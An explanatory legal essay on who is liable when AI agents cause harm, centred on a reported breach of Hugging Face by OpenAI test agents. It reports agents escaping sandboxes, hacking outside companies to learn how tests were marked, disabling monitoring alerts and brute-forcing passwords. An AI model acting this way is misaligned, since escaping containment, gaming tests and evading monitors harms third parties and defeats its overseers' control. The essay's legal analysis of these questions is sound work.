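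Hugging Face would find it hardest to show a kind of loss that courts will compensate. Courts readily compensate people for injuries and damaged property, but often refuse to do so for purely financial loss, partly because one accident can cost an enormous number of people money. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), a contractor's digger cut the power to an English factory that was melting metal. The factory recovered £368 for the damaged metal in its furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It could not recover the £1,767 it lost from being unable to melt four more batches while the power was off. California's Supreme Court similarly held in 2019 that businesses near the Aliso Canyon gas leak could not recover in negligence for the income they lost after residents moved out.

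Hugging Face's costs probably consist mostly of staff time, outside investigators and new credentials. The $100 million that Delangue requested was for computing power to build defences, so it does not measure the company's losses. If the agents corrupted files or disabled servers, a court might treat the cost of restoring them as damage to property, but copying a code repository leaves the original unchanged. California's rule against negligence claims for purely financial loss has exceptions where the two sides have a special relationship. OpenAI was also a Hugging Face customer, and a claim under Hugging Face's terms of service might be more likely to succeed, if the terms cover conduct like this. A company can recover financial losses under contract law, usually without proving that the other side was careless.

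### The kind of harm and the route to it

A careless defendant does not have to pay for every consequence of its carelessness. Two cases from the 1960s that law students still study show where courts in the British tradition set the limit.

In 1951 the crew of the ship *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and it drifted to a wharf where men were welding. The wharf's manager stopped the work until he was satisfied that the oil would not burn on water. Two days after the work resumed, hot metal apparently ignited cotton waste floating in the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961) the Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, held that the ship's operators did not have to pay for the fire. They should have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf's slipways, but the trial judge had found that they could not reasonably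 have known it would burn on water.

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh went for a tea break and left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys took a lamp into the tent. It fell down the hole, and the paraffin vaporised and exploded, badly burning one of the boys, who was eight. The lower courts rejected his claim because nobody could have foreseen an explosion. The House of Lords allowed his appeal because it was foreseeable that a child playing with a paraffin lamp might be burned, even though these burns came about in an unusual way.

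A defendant is therefore liable only if the kind of harm was foreseeable, but the exact way it happened need not have been. Neither decision binds American courts, but many apply nearly the same test, asking whether the harm came from the sort of danger that made the conduct careless.

OpenAI's best argument would resemble the one that won in *The Wagon Mound*. On 7 July its staff could foresee more trouble on OpenAI's own network, such as an overloaded server or a spoiled test. OpenAI might say that a break-in at another company was a different kind of harm, just as fire was different from fouling by oil in that case. The escapes also depended on flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI could quote Hugging Face's Delangue, who said on television in August that the attack "felt very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

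Hugging Face would compare the breach to the boy's burns. The harm was an intrusion into a computer that the agents had no permission to use. They had already taken control of one such computer, OpenAI's package server, and used it to reach the internet. From there they could reach other people's computers, so the next intrusion could easily be outside the company. The new flaws were part of how the breach happened, as the vapour was part of how the boy was burned. Hugging Face would not have to show that OpenAI should have thought of Hugging Face by name, since "a company whose computers are on the internet" is probably specific enough. The number of agents would also be a weak defence, because courts seldom require a defendant to foresee how bad the harm will be.

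Hugging Face has the stronger argument. OpenAI could rely on its version for the spreadsheet agent's failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May, but by July it had seen agents succeed.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, goes further. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in an environment they could exploit. CBS News reports that Bonta also pointed out that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings are weaker evidence than the alert of 27 June, which was about a particular server. A developer can't work out what to fix in its own tests from a general warning that criminals may attack computers with AI.

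### What a precaution is worth

A company can foresee a danger and still act reasonably if the danger is small and the precaution expensive. The *Wagon Mound* fire produced a second case in 1966, when the owners of two ships at the wharf sued. This time the evidence showed that a competent ship's engineer would have known of a small risk of fire. The Privy Council held the operators liable, because it would have been easy to prevent the spill and they had no good reason to let the oil escape. (The wharf's owners had had a reason not to argue in the first case that fire was foreseeable, since their own men had been welding above the oil.)

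The American judge Learned Hand turned this comparison into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody on board. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident without it and L the loss the accident would cause, then failing to take the precaution is careless when

B < P × L.

In an example with invented figures, pausing an agent test costs $200,000 and a breach would cost $20 million. If the risk of a breach is 0.5 per cent and a pause would remove it, the pause saves 0.005 × $20 million, or $100,000 on average. That is less than the pause costs, so carrying on is reasonable. Then an alert shows that agents have got into a server they were supposed to leave alone, and the risk rises to 5 per cent. A pause now saves $1 million on average, five times its cost, so carrying on is careless.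 The break-even point is a risk of 1 per cent.

A warning can make a decision that was sensible on Monday negligent on Tuesday, even though the test and the price of a pause haven't changed. A pause may also be the wrong precaution to consider. At a risk of 0.5 per cent, pausing 20 separate tests would cost $4 million and save only $2 million. But if a permanent repair costing $1 million made all 20 tests safe, the company should pay for it.

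L includes other people's losses. A developer that counted only its own losses would have set L fairly low for the Hugging Face breach and taken too little care.

No court could estimate these numbers for OpenAI with any confidence. Jurors would already know about the breach when they estimated P, and the drawbridge mock trial, which used the same formula, suggests they would estimate it too high. Californian juries do not usually hear the formula anyway, because the judge asks them what a reasonably careful person would have done. Still, the formula helps separate two defences OpenAI might offer. "We thought the risk was small" is about P, and "stopping would have set us back" is about B. The first became hard to maintain after 5 July, when responders judged the compromise serious enough to take the server offline. The second may be true, but OpenAI would have to put a figure on the delay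 and show that it was large.

OpenAI can also argue in its defence that the whole industry has the same problem. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded to California's lawsuit by saying that it singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. In negligence, common practice is evidence of reasonable care but is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the coal barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand still held the owners liable because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt an available device. Pusateri's remark may also hurt OpenAI in later cases, because it implies that every major lab, including OpenAI, can foresee the problem.

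### How published incidents change the next case

The Indian Express notes that if agents break into other organisations more often, plaintiffs will find it easier to argue that such breaches are foreseeable. Each incident raises the estimate of P that a careful developer should use in the formula. This applies even to developers who were not involved, since a careful company reads reports of its rivals' accidents.

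Californian courts have long dealt with a similar question in cases about landlords and crime. In *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993), a woman who had been raped at work sued the shopping centre for not hiring security guards. The state's Supreme Court rejected her claim because the owners had no notice of similar violent crimes there. Guards are expensive, so the court wanted strong evidence that the owners should have expected an attack. A cheap precaution, such as a better lock or a light, requires less evidence. By the same reasoning, a court could find a developer with no previous incidents careless for giving all its agents one login, but would probably not expect it to have halted its research.

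By December 2026 a developer in a new case would face a long list of earlier incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, the break-ins during Irregular's tests, the Medicare portal and any others that had become public. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also mentions OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. A developer that now relies on a monitor that its agents can access would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen one of them disabling it.

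The earlier incident has to resemble the new one, though. Past sandbox escapes are weak evidence of whether an agent will, for example, blackmail somebody. Companies also supply much of this evidence themselves. The non-profit's complaint quotes OpenAI's own account of its test. A company that expects to be sued has a reason to publish less, and other developers would then have fewer reported accidents to learn from.

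### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on someone else's behalf and under their control. Software can't agree to anything, so American law treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it. This means AI companies can't shift blame to their software, but it also spares them the rule that makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work.

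Under that rule, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it took every care. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to a Coast Guard ship in a Brooklyn dry dock turned some wheels that let in water, and the ship slid off its supports. The court held the government liable even though nobody could have predicted what he did, because sailors coming and going at night were bound to do some damage, and such damage was part of running a ship.

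Hugging Face has to prove that OpenAI itself was at fault, because software is not an employee whose wrongdoing the company could be liable for. If OpenAI had hired 700 people to attempt the hacking exercises, and they had broken into Hugging Face to find out how the tests were marked, Hugging Face might not have needed to prove that OpenAI was careless. An employee who breaks an instruction can still be acting within the job, and these employees would have been trying, however badly, to get their work done.

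In the Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, Jack Nelson, the chief information security officer of the software company Ivanti, compares a developer to a tiger's owner who puts no lock on the cage. Courts have traditionally held a tiger's owner liable for the harm it does even if he locked the cage, so the comparison implies a stricter rule than Nelson may have intended. No court has yet extended that rule to AI agents.

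Many legal rules depend on what a wrongdoer intended. AI programs, or at least present ones, do not have intentions as people do, so someone who uses a program to do the same harm might escape those rules. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose holding the people and companies behind the program to an objective standard, which would not require a court to find intent in the program itself. The court could presume that those people and companies intended the reasonably foreseeable results of using the program, or it could ask whether they took reasonable care to reduce the risk.

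This would change little in Hugging Face's negligence claim, because negligence already uses an objective standard. It would matter more in claims that require intention, such as trespass to goods, which covers deliberate interference with someone else's computer. OpenAI could argue that no person deliberately interfered with anything. On Ayres and Balkin's view, that argument would fail if the interference was foreseeable. The proposal is harder to accept for serious crimes, because imprisoning people on the ground that they must have intended what they should have foreseen would mean treating a careless engineer much like a hacker.

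Under an objective standard, a court would ask what a reasonable company should have foreseen, so a company whose agent did something unforeseeable would still have a defence.

### Intention and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. One of its central offences is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. If an OpenAI engineer had done that to Hugging Face, prosecutors would have a simple case. But the agents did it, and no court has decided how to establish intention when a program carries out the intrusion.

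Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies were trying to hack anyone. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, thinks the department has laws it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. The CFAA offers only limited help in such a case. It punishes reckless damage to a computer only if the person accessed the computer intentionally, and a company can recklessly leave a sandbox open without intending to enter somebody else's server.

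A prosecutor could try to get around the problem by arguing wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), discussed in a law firm's advisory on Mondaq, the Supreme Court held that a person counts as knowing a fact if he believes it is very probably true and deliberately avoids finding out. Neither carelessness nor recklessness is enough. OpenAI's responders knew in June that agents were getting into the company's own network. To be wilfully blind to the July attack, somebody would have had to believe that agents would very probably break into other companies, and deliberately avoid finding out. There is no public evidence of that. Even if there were, it would show only knowledge, and the offence requires intention.

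Adding up what different teams knew would not help much, because partial knowledge spread across several employees does not amount to an intent to break in. A federal appeals court did allow employees' knowledge to be combined in a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, which had failed to report large cash transactions.

Victims can also bring civil claims under the CFAA if they lost at least $5,000 in a year, including the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion. Hugging Face could therefore claim for purely financial loss, which it may not be able to recover in negligence. But its case on fault, which is good in negligence, would be doubtful under the CFAA, because it would have to prove intentional access and the Act expressly rules out claims for negligently designed software.

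### Amazon v. Perplexity

On 4 August 2026 (some news reports give the date as 5 August), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, became the first federal appeals court to rule on AI agents and the CFAA, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Perplexity makes a browser with an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon using the customer's own login. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and then sued. A trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' accounts while the case continued, but the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order.

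The judges thought Amazon would probably lose on the CFAA because the customers, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers through the assistant. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for shopping with an agent, and they applied an old principle that courts should read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour.

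The ruling bears only partly on the Hugging Face breach. Amazon's customers had their own accounts and had asked Perplexity's assistant to shop for them, whereas nobody entitled to use Hugging Face's servers had asked OpenAI's agents to access them. The court also limited its decision to the record before it, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, including in tort, the branch of law that covers negligence. FindLaw reports that Amazon asked the full court on 18 August to rehear the case.

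The point the court did decide would hurt OpenAI in one respect and help it in another. If an agent is a tool, whoever uses it does the accessing. In July there was no customer between OpenAI and its agents, so OpenAI was the user and could not easily argue that someone else had entered Hugging Face's servers. But a tool has no intentions, which would help OpenAI in a criminal case. A prosecutor who wanted to prove a guilty mind by citing the agents' own statements that the attack was out of bounds would have to explain how a tool could have one.

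California's hacking law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses "or causes to be accessed" any computer. This is broader than the CFAA, since a company can cause access without carrying it out, though it must still do so knowingly. Amazon also relied on this law and lost on the same ground, because the court found that customers, not Perplexity, were behind the access. OpenAI would have more trouble with that argument, for the reason just given, and would have to rely on its staff's lack of knowledge.

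### Prosecutors and the FTC

No criminal charges over the breach had become public by the start of December 2026. Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, told a congressional hearing that the bureau should pursue people who create models that go rogue "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". None of the developers whose agents broke into other systems in 2026 seems to fit that description. But Patel was explaining where the FBI should spend its resources, and he did not say that careless companies were acting lawfully. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, spoke more broadly, saying that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law.

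The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair business practices without proving that a company intended harm. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, objects to treating AI tools as independent actors and wants to use the agency's existing powers. According to Brinsa, he suggested that the FTC's authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches might extend to AI developers.

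In 2024 Ferguson dissented when the FTC took action against Rytr, an AI writing service that people could use to produce fake reviews. He argued that the maker of a tool with lawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will break the law with it. That limit would be of little use to OpenAI here, since no customer was involved. "Has reason to know" is also close to the foreseeability test in negligence.

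An earlier FTC case suggests how the agency might argue. Hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole customers' payment details. Wyndham argued that it had no fair notice of how much security the law required. An appeals court rejected this in 2015, partly because a company that has already been hacked twice should realise that the money it saves on security may not justify the risk. Wyndham was the victim of the hacking, whereas OpenAI's own agents carried it out, but OpenAI had also seen its containment fail before it carried on.

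### The lawsuits so far

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit in New York, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that LASST wants a court order, not damages, and that OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". Hugging Face is not a party. Only the owner or lessee of a computer or its data can sue under California's hacking law, so LASST relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff sue over a business practice that breaks another law. LASST must still show that it lost money or property itself. It says it had to divert staff and funds to deal with the breach, and California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. If the judge does not accept it here, the case could end before the court considers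 what OpenAI should have foreseen.

According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems and that OpenAI's staff caused this with actual knowledge or in wilful blindness. The claim about the agents is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's view that an agent is a tool. The claim about the staff matters more, but it is difficult to prove for the same reasons as under the CFAA. One of the orders LASST wants would forbid OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorised access, but if an agent broke out unexpectedly, OpenAI could say that it had obeyed the order. LASST also requests an order against unfair practices, which need not be knowing, and this would do more to change how OpenAI runs its tests.

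Atkins (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*, reports a much more ambitious case from 12 November, in which several non-profits asked a California court to freeze the development of advanced AI at five companies. They cited disasters that the companies' executives have said could happen. A judge would probably find it easier to regulate one company's testing than to halt a whole field of research.

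California's suit of 16 November against OpenAI is the most serious legal action so far. California Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of unfair competition, which includes misleading the public about how safely it tests its models, and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to a whole community. No court has ruled on either claim. Several states had already put pressure on OpenAI. Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a joint demand from 15 states for more openness. Other state lawsuits against OpenAI are about harm to people who use its chatbot.

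IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each loss of control counted as one violation, the penalty would be about $200,000 for each of the two OpenAI entities in the suit, a trivial amount for them. Misleading statements could cost much more, because a court may count violations by the number of people the statements reached. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 a violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it complains of.

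For the nuisance claim, the court has to weigh the danger against the social value of what OpenAI does. California argues that unsafe testing is worth less than the harm it could cause. This is roughly Hand's comparison, but the state wants an order covering future conduct, so the judge will look mainly at the risk that remains. Even if OpenAI persuades the judge that nobody could have expected the July attack, it may still lose if its agents are likely to do something similar again. Its better argument is that it has strengthened its safeguards since the breach, as Pusateri has begun to say, but it will have to show that they work.

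## Three legislative answers to the defence that the agent acted unexpectedly

A company whose agent has harmed somebody can offer two similar excuses: that the agent acted on its own, or that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. California now forbids companies to argue that the agent acted on its own, but still lets them argue that the harm was unforeseeable. A new European Union law rejects both excuses in most cases, though it protects only individuals. A bill announced in the US Senate would punish some companies that knew their agents could hack, even if they never expected an attack.

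### California's AB 316

The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by Assembly Bill 316, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to lawsuits against a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The same section still allows "evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence that other people or organisations share the fault. When Assembly member Maggy Krell introduced the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) that January, it contained only a definition of AI and the ban. Amendments of 2 September clarified which defences and evidence remained, according to an analysis for the state Senate by the California Legislature (2025). A week later the Assembly accepted the Senate's changes by 78 votes to none, according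 to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

A company could truthfully say "it acted on its own" after nearly every accident involving an agent, because agents are built to choose their own steps. If that were a defence, companies could escape liability because of the feature they sell. The claim "we could not have foreseen it" depends on what a careful company could have known beforehand, so evidence can disprove it. If Hugging Face sued over the July breach in California, OpenAI could not use the agents' independence as a defence. It could still argue that a careful developer would not have expected the agents to attack another company, and Hugging Face would reply with the alert of 27 June.

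The two defences can be hard to separate in practice. California lets a careless defendant argue that a later, extraordinary event was the real cause of the harm, and a company might say that its agent's behaviour was such an event. AB 316 seems to rule out this argument if the company means that the agent acted independently, but to allow it if the company means that nobody could have expected such behaviour. A judge may have to tell the jury to ignore that the agent chose the step, and to consider only whether a careful company would have expected steps of that kind.

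A defendant can also point to the fault of any other "person or entity", including a supplier or a customer but presumably not the agent itself. The ban covers only defendants who developed, modified or used the AI. Railway did none of these in the PocketOS case, so it could probably still blame a "rogue customer AI" in a Californian court.

*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office, calls AB 316 a "simple but powerful guardrail". The law firm Baker Botts more accurately calls its prohibition "narrow but targeted". The law creates no new grounds to sue, and a plaintiff still has to prove negligence or some other claim. Baker Botts writes that some developers have tried the autonomy defence, but courts would probably have rejected it anyway, as the Canadian tribunal did in Air Canada's case. In practice, the law may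 mainly stop a company from telling a jury that its agent was to blame.

### The EU directive: defect without fault

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Older summaries, including the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), give 9 December because a correction changed the date in May 2026. Member states must write the directive's rules into national law, and injured people sue under that law.

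A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive counts software as a product, so it covers a commercial AI agent even if the company gives the agent away. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it, what it will be connected to and whether it can keep learning after it is sold. The directive's preamble, which guides judges but does not bind them, adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm from that behaviour. If Matthias's adaptive lift injured somebody in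 Europe, its manufacturer would be unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the lift had learned the harmful behaviour on its own.

Surprising behaviour is not always a defect. An agent that deletes a folder after its owner has twice confirmed the command may be as safe as anyone is entitled to expect, even if the owner is upset. Courts have yet to decide how much safety people are entitled to expect from an agent. A vendor's warning that its agent may not do what the user intended could lower those expectations, since judges also consider how a product is presented. But a vendor can't use a contract to limit or exclude its liability to an injured person, so a "solely responsible" clause would not defeat that person's claim.

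### When nobody could have found the defect

The manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Whether the company itself knew about the defect makes no difference. The EU's Court of Justice took this view in 1997 about a similar defence in an earlier directive, but it added that the knowledge must have been accessible. The court's adviser in that case gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes a finding in Chinese in a local journal, and said a European manufacturer could not be expected to have read it. OpenAI's system cards and METR's reports are much more accessible than the article in that example.

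This excuse is much narrower than the one available in negligence. A company sued for negligence can argue that testing for the fault would have cost too much given the small risk. Under the directive, that argument generally fails because the fault was still discoverable. Of the four positions a surprised company may be in, only the first, a truly unforeseeable act, comes close to qualifying for the excuse.

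The defence also depends on what people could discover after release, while the manufacturer still controls the product, and being able to supply updates counts as control. If a developer releases an agent in January and in March researchers publish a way to find its fault, the developer probably can't rely on what people knew in January to excuse an accident in May. Member states may remove the defence for particular kinds of product, under certain conditions.

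Whether developers could have found the defect depends largely, as foreseeability does, on how broadly the parties describe it. "The agent tries to get past refusals" describes a fault that developers could find by 2026. A developer would prefer a narrower description, such as "after 1,800 failed actions, the agent attacks a company whose name resembles its target's". The broader description fits the directive better, because a defect is a lack of safety rather than a particular accident.

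The developer usually holds the logs that a claimant needs. Once she has made a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes the case excessively hard to prove, she may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. American courts can make similar inferences without a directive. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without access to the underlying data.

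### Who can claim, and for which losses

Only human beings have a right to compensation under the directive, though others can bring claims for them, and an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the claim. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data, with exceptions for professional use. These invented cases involve a defective agent sold after 8 December 2026.

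| Who suffers | What happens | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A patient | An agent crashes a hospital's computers and she is injured | Covered |
| A family | An agent deletes their holiday photos | Covered, if they suffer a loss that the law compensates |
| A hobbyist | An agent copies her private files without changing them | Not covered, because it destroyed and corrupted nothing |
| A traveller | An agent deletes a rental firm's bookings and he has to pay for a taxi | Probably not covered, because the data were the firm's |
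| A software company | An agent steals its passwords and it has to pay investigators | Not covered, because a company cannot claim |

As a company, Hugging Face therefore could not claim under the directive. Even if it could, most of its losses would probably not be covered, because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. A company whose systems are breached has to rely on national rules about negligence or contracts.

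The directive also covers agents on sale better than agents under test, although many of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during training or tests. A manufacturer is not liable if it never put the product on the market or into service, which means first using it commercially in the EU. An experimental model that a developer runs only in the United States would probably be outside the directive even if it injured somebody in France.

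For agents that are sold, the rules make it easier for an injured person to claim against a long chain of suppliers. If several companies are liable for the same damage, she can claim full compensation from any one of them, and the companies can divide the amount among themselves afterwards. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can claim against its importer or authorised representative. Her own fault may reduce her compensation, but a third party's contribution to the damage does not.

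The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made fault easier to prove and could have helped companies as well as individuals. In February 2025, it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill on AI agents that hack without anyone intending them to. The current CFAA fits such cases poorly because its central offences require intention. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators the day before the announcement that some laws depend on a standard of intent written for human perpetrators.

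According to MeriTalk, the bill would apply parts of the CFAA to operators (roughly, deployers or users) that knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they "knew, or had reason to know" of an agent's hacking capabilities and lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop operators or developers from committing, attempting or conspiring to commit hacking offences.

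"Knowingly" appears to require that operators know they are running an agent, but not that they know it will break into anything. This would protect an office manager who doesn't know that his accounting software contains an agent.

"Recklessly" usually means that someone is aware of a substantial and unjustified risk and takes it anyway. A landlord who knows that a stair is rotten and does nothing may well be reckless, while a father who leaves a pan handle sticking out without thinking of the toddler is careless but not reckless.

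It is less clear who has to be reckless. MeriTalk's wording attaches the recklessness to the agent, but software cannot be aware of a risk in the way criminal law normally requires. MeriTalk also quotes a *Washington Post* article in which Hawley said his bill would make users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". Under that rule, an operator that had no idea of the danger would not be guilty. If a court instead has to decide whether the agent's conduct would have been reckless in a person, even a careful operator could be guilty. The bill's text needs to be clear about this because people could go to prison under it.

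A developer "knew" of a capability if somebody there was actually aware of it, though prosecutors and defence lawyers may disagree about which employees count. It "had reason to know" if it had information from which a reasonable person would have inferred that the capability existed. American lawyers often distinguish this from "should have known", which can include a duty to find out. A developer that never tested its agent for hacking ability might therefore argue that it had no reason to know. But by late 2026 that argument would be hard to believe from the maker of a strong coding agent, given how many such agents had been in the news for hacking.

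Under the bill, the developer only has to know what the agent can do, not expect the agent to do it. OpenAI would plainly meet this condition for a model that did well on ExploitGym, even if an attack surprised everyone at the company. Foreseeability would matter mainly when the court decided whether the safeguards were reasonable, because that depends on which dangers a careful developer would consider.

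### An invented developer and an invented operator

Suppose a software company, Corvane, makes an agent that finds missing invoices. In tests before release, the agent solves 30 of 100 hacking exercises. Corvane adds an instruction not to attack anything, but does not limit which systems the agent can contact or set an alarm for repeated login failures.

Hallam Tiles, a wholesaler, starts using the agent. On Monday it reaches a supplier's login page and tries 200 passwords. The supplier phones Hallam's credit manager to complain, but she leaves the agent running because it has already saved her a week's work. On Wednesday the agent gets into the supplier's system and overwrites its records.

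Corvane may never have imagined that an invoice agent would attack a supplier, as it says, but its own test showed that the agent could hack. The case against it would depend on its safeguards, and a one-sentence instruction looks inadequate when a list of permitted addresses would have been easy to add. Corvane would have a much better defence if it had restricted the agent to customer-approved addresses, tested the restriction, and lost control of the agent only because of an unknown flaw in somebody else's software.

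Hallam knowingly ran the agent. If the agent had got into the account on Monday, before anybody complained, the manager would not have been aware of a particular risk and so would not have been reckless. After the phone call she knew what the agent was doing and let it continue, so Hallam is probably liable for Wednesday's damage. If the court has to judge the agent's own conduct, though, Hallam might also have been liable for a break-in on Monday, since a person who tries 200 passwords on a stranger's account is at least reckless.

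If the supplier sued in California, AB 316 would stop both companies from arguing that the agent caused the harm independently. The supplier could not claim compensation under the EU directive, because it is a company.

An operator could also be a private individual. Axios reports that an Australian man asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. He knew he was running an agent, but it would be harsh to call him reckless unless he also knew that it might do something like this.

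### Status in December 2026

Reports differ on whether the senators have formally introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that they had. But Hawley's news release of the same day, carried by Targeted News Service, says only that they "announced" it. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote on 2 October that they planned to introduce it.

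No vote on the bill had become public by the start of December. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) had predicted that the bill would probably not advance so late in this Congress, and the privacy professionals' association IAPP thought any AI safety law might be unlikely before the November election. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and Hawley and Murphy would have to reintroduce it. Even if Congress passed the bill, prosecutors could not use its new offences against OpenAI for the July breach, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

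### Would liability make companies more careful?

Hawley defends the bill by arguing that companies will take more care if they have to pay. He made this argument on 30 September while chairing a hearing of a Senate homeland security subcommittee, where he told colleagues that AI agents are "a product". According to MeriTalk, his principle is "if you break it, you pay for it". The bill does not provide for strict liability, because a developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable. Hawley's slogan does suggest strict liability, though, and Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, describes him as pushing for it. A 2025 bill that Hawley sponsored with Senator Dick Durbin is closer to the European approach. It would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims, according to *Hawley, Durbin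 Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by Senator Hawley's office.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also thinks liability encourages safety, telling a House committee in September that "the creators are liable" is the best guarantee of it and that Congress should not give the companies "a blank check" (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Asked about the Hugging Face breach a week later, he said that OpenAI's management was responsible, not a collection of agents, according to the Indonesian report *Trump Tak Beri Perlindungan Hukum Pengembang AI* (2026). Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*, quotes him as saying, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility".

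Bessent's claim that the companies wanted an exemption is only partly fair. FedScoop reports that OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI, but that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. That waiver sounds more like permission for rivals to talk to one another without breaking competition law than protection from victims' claims.

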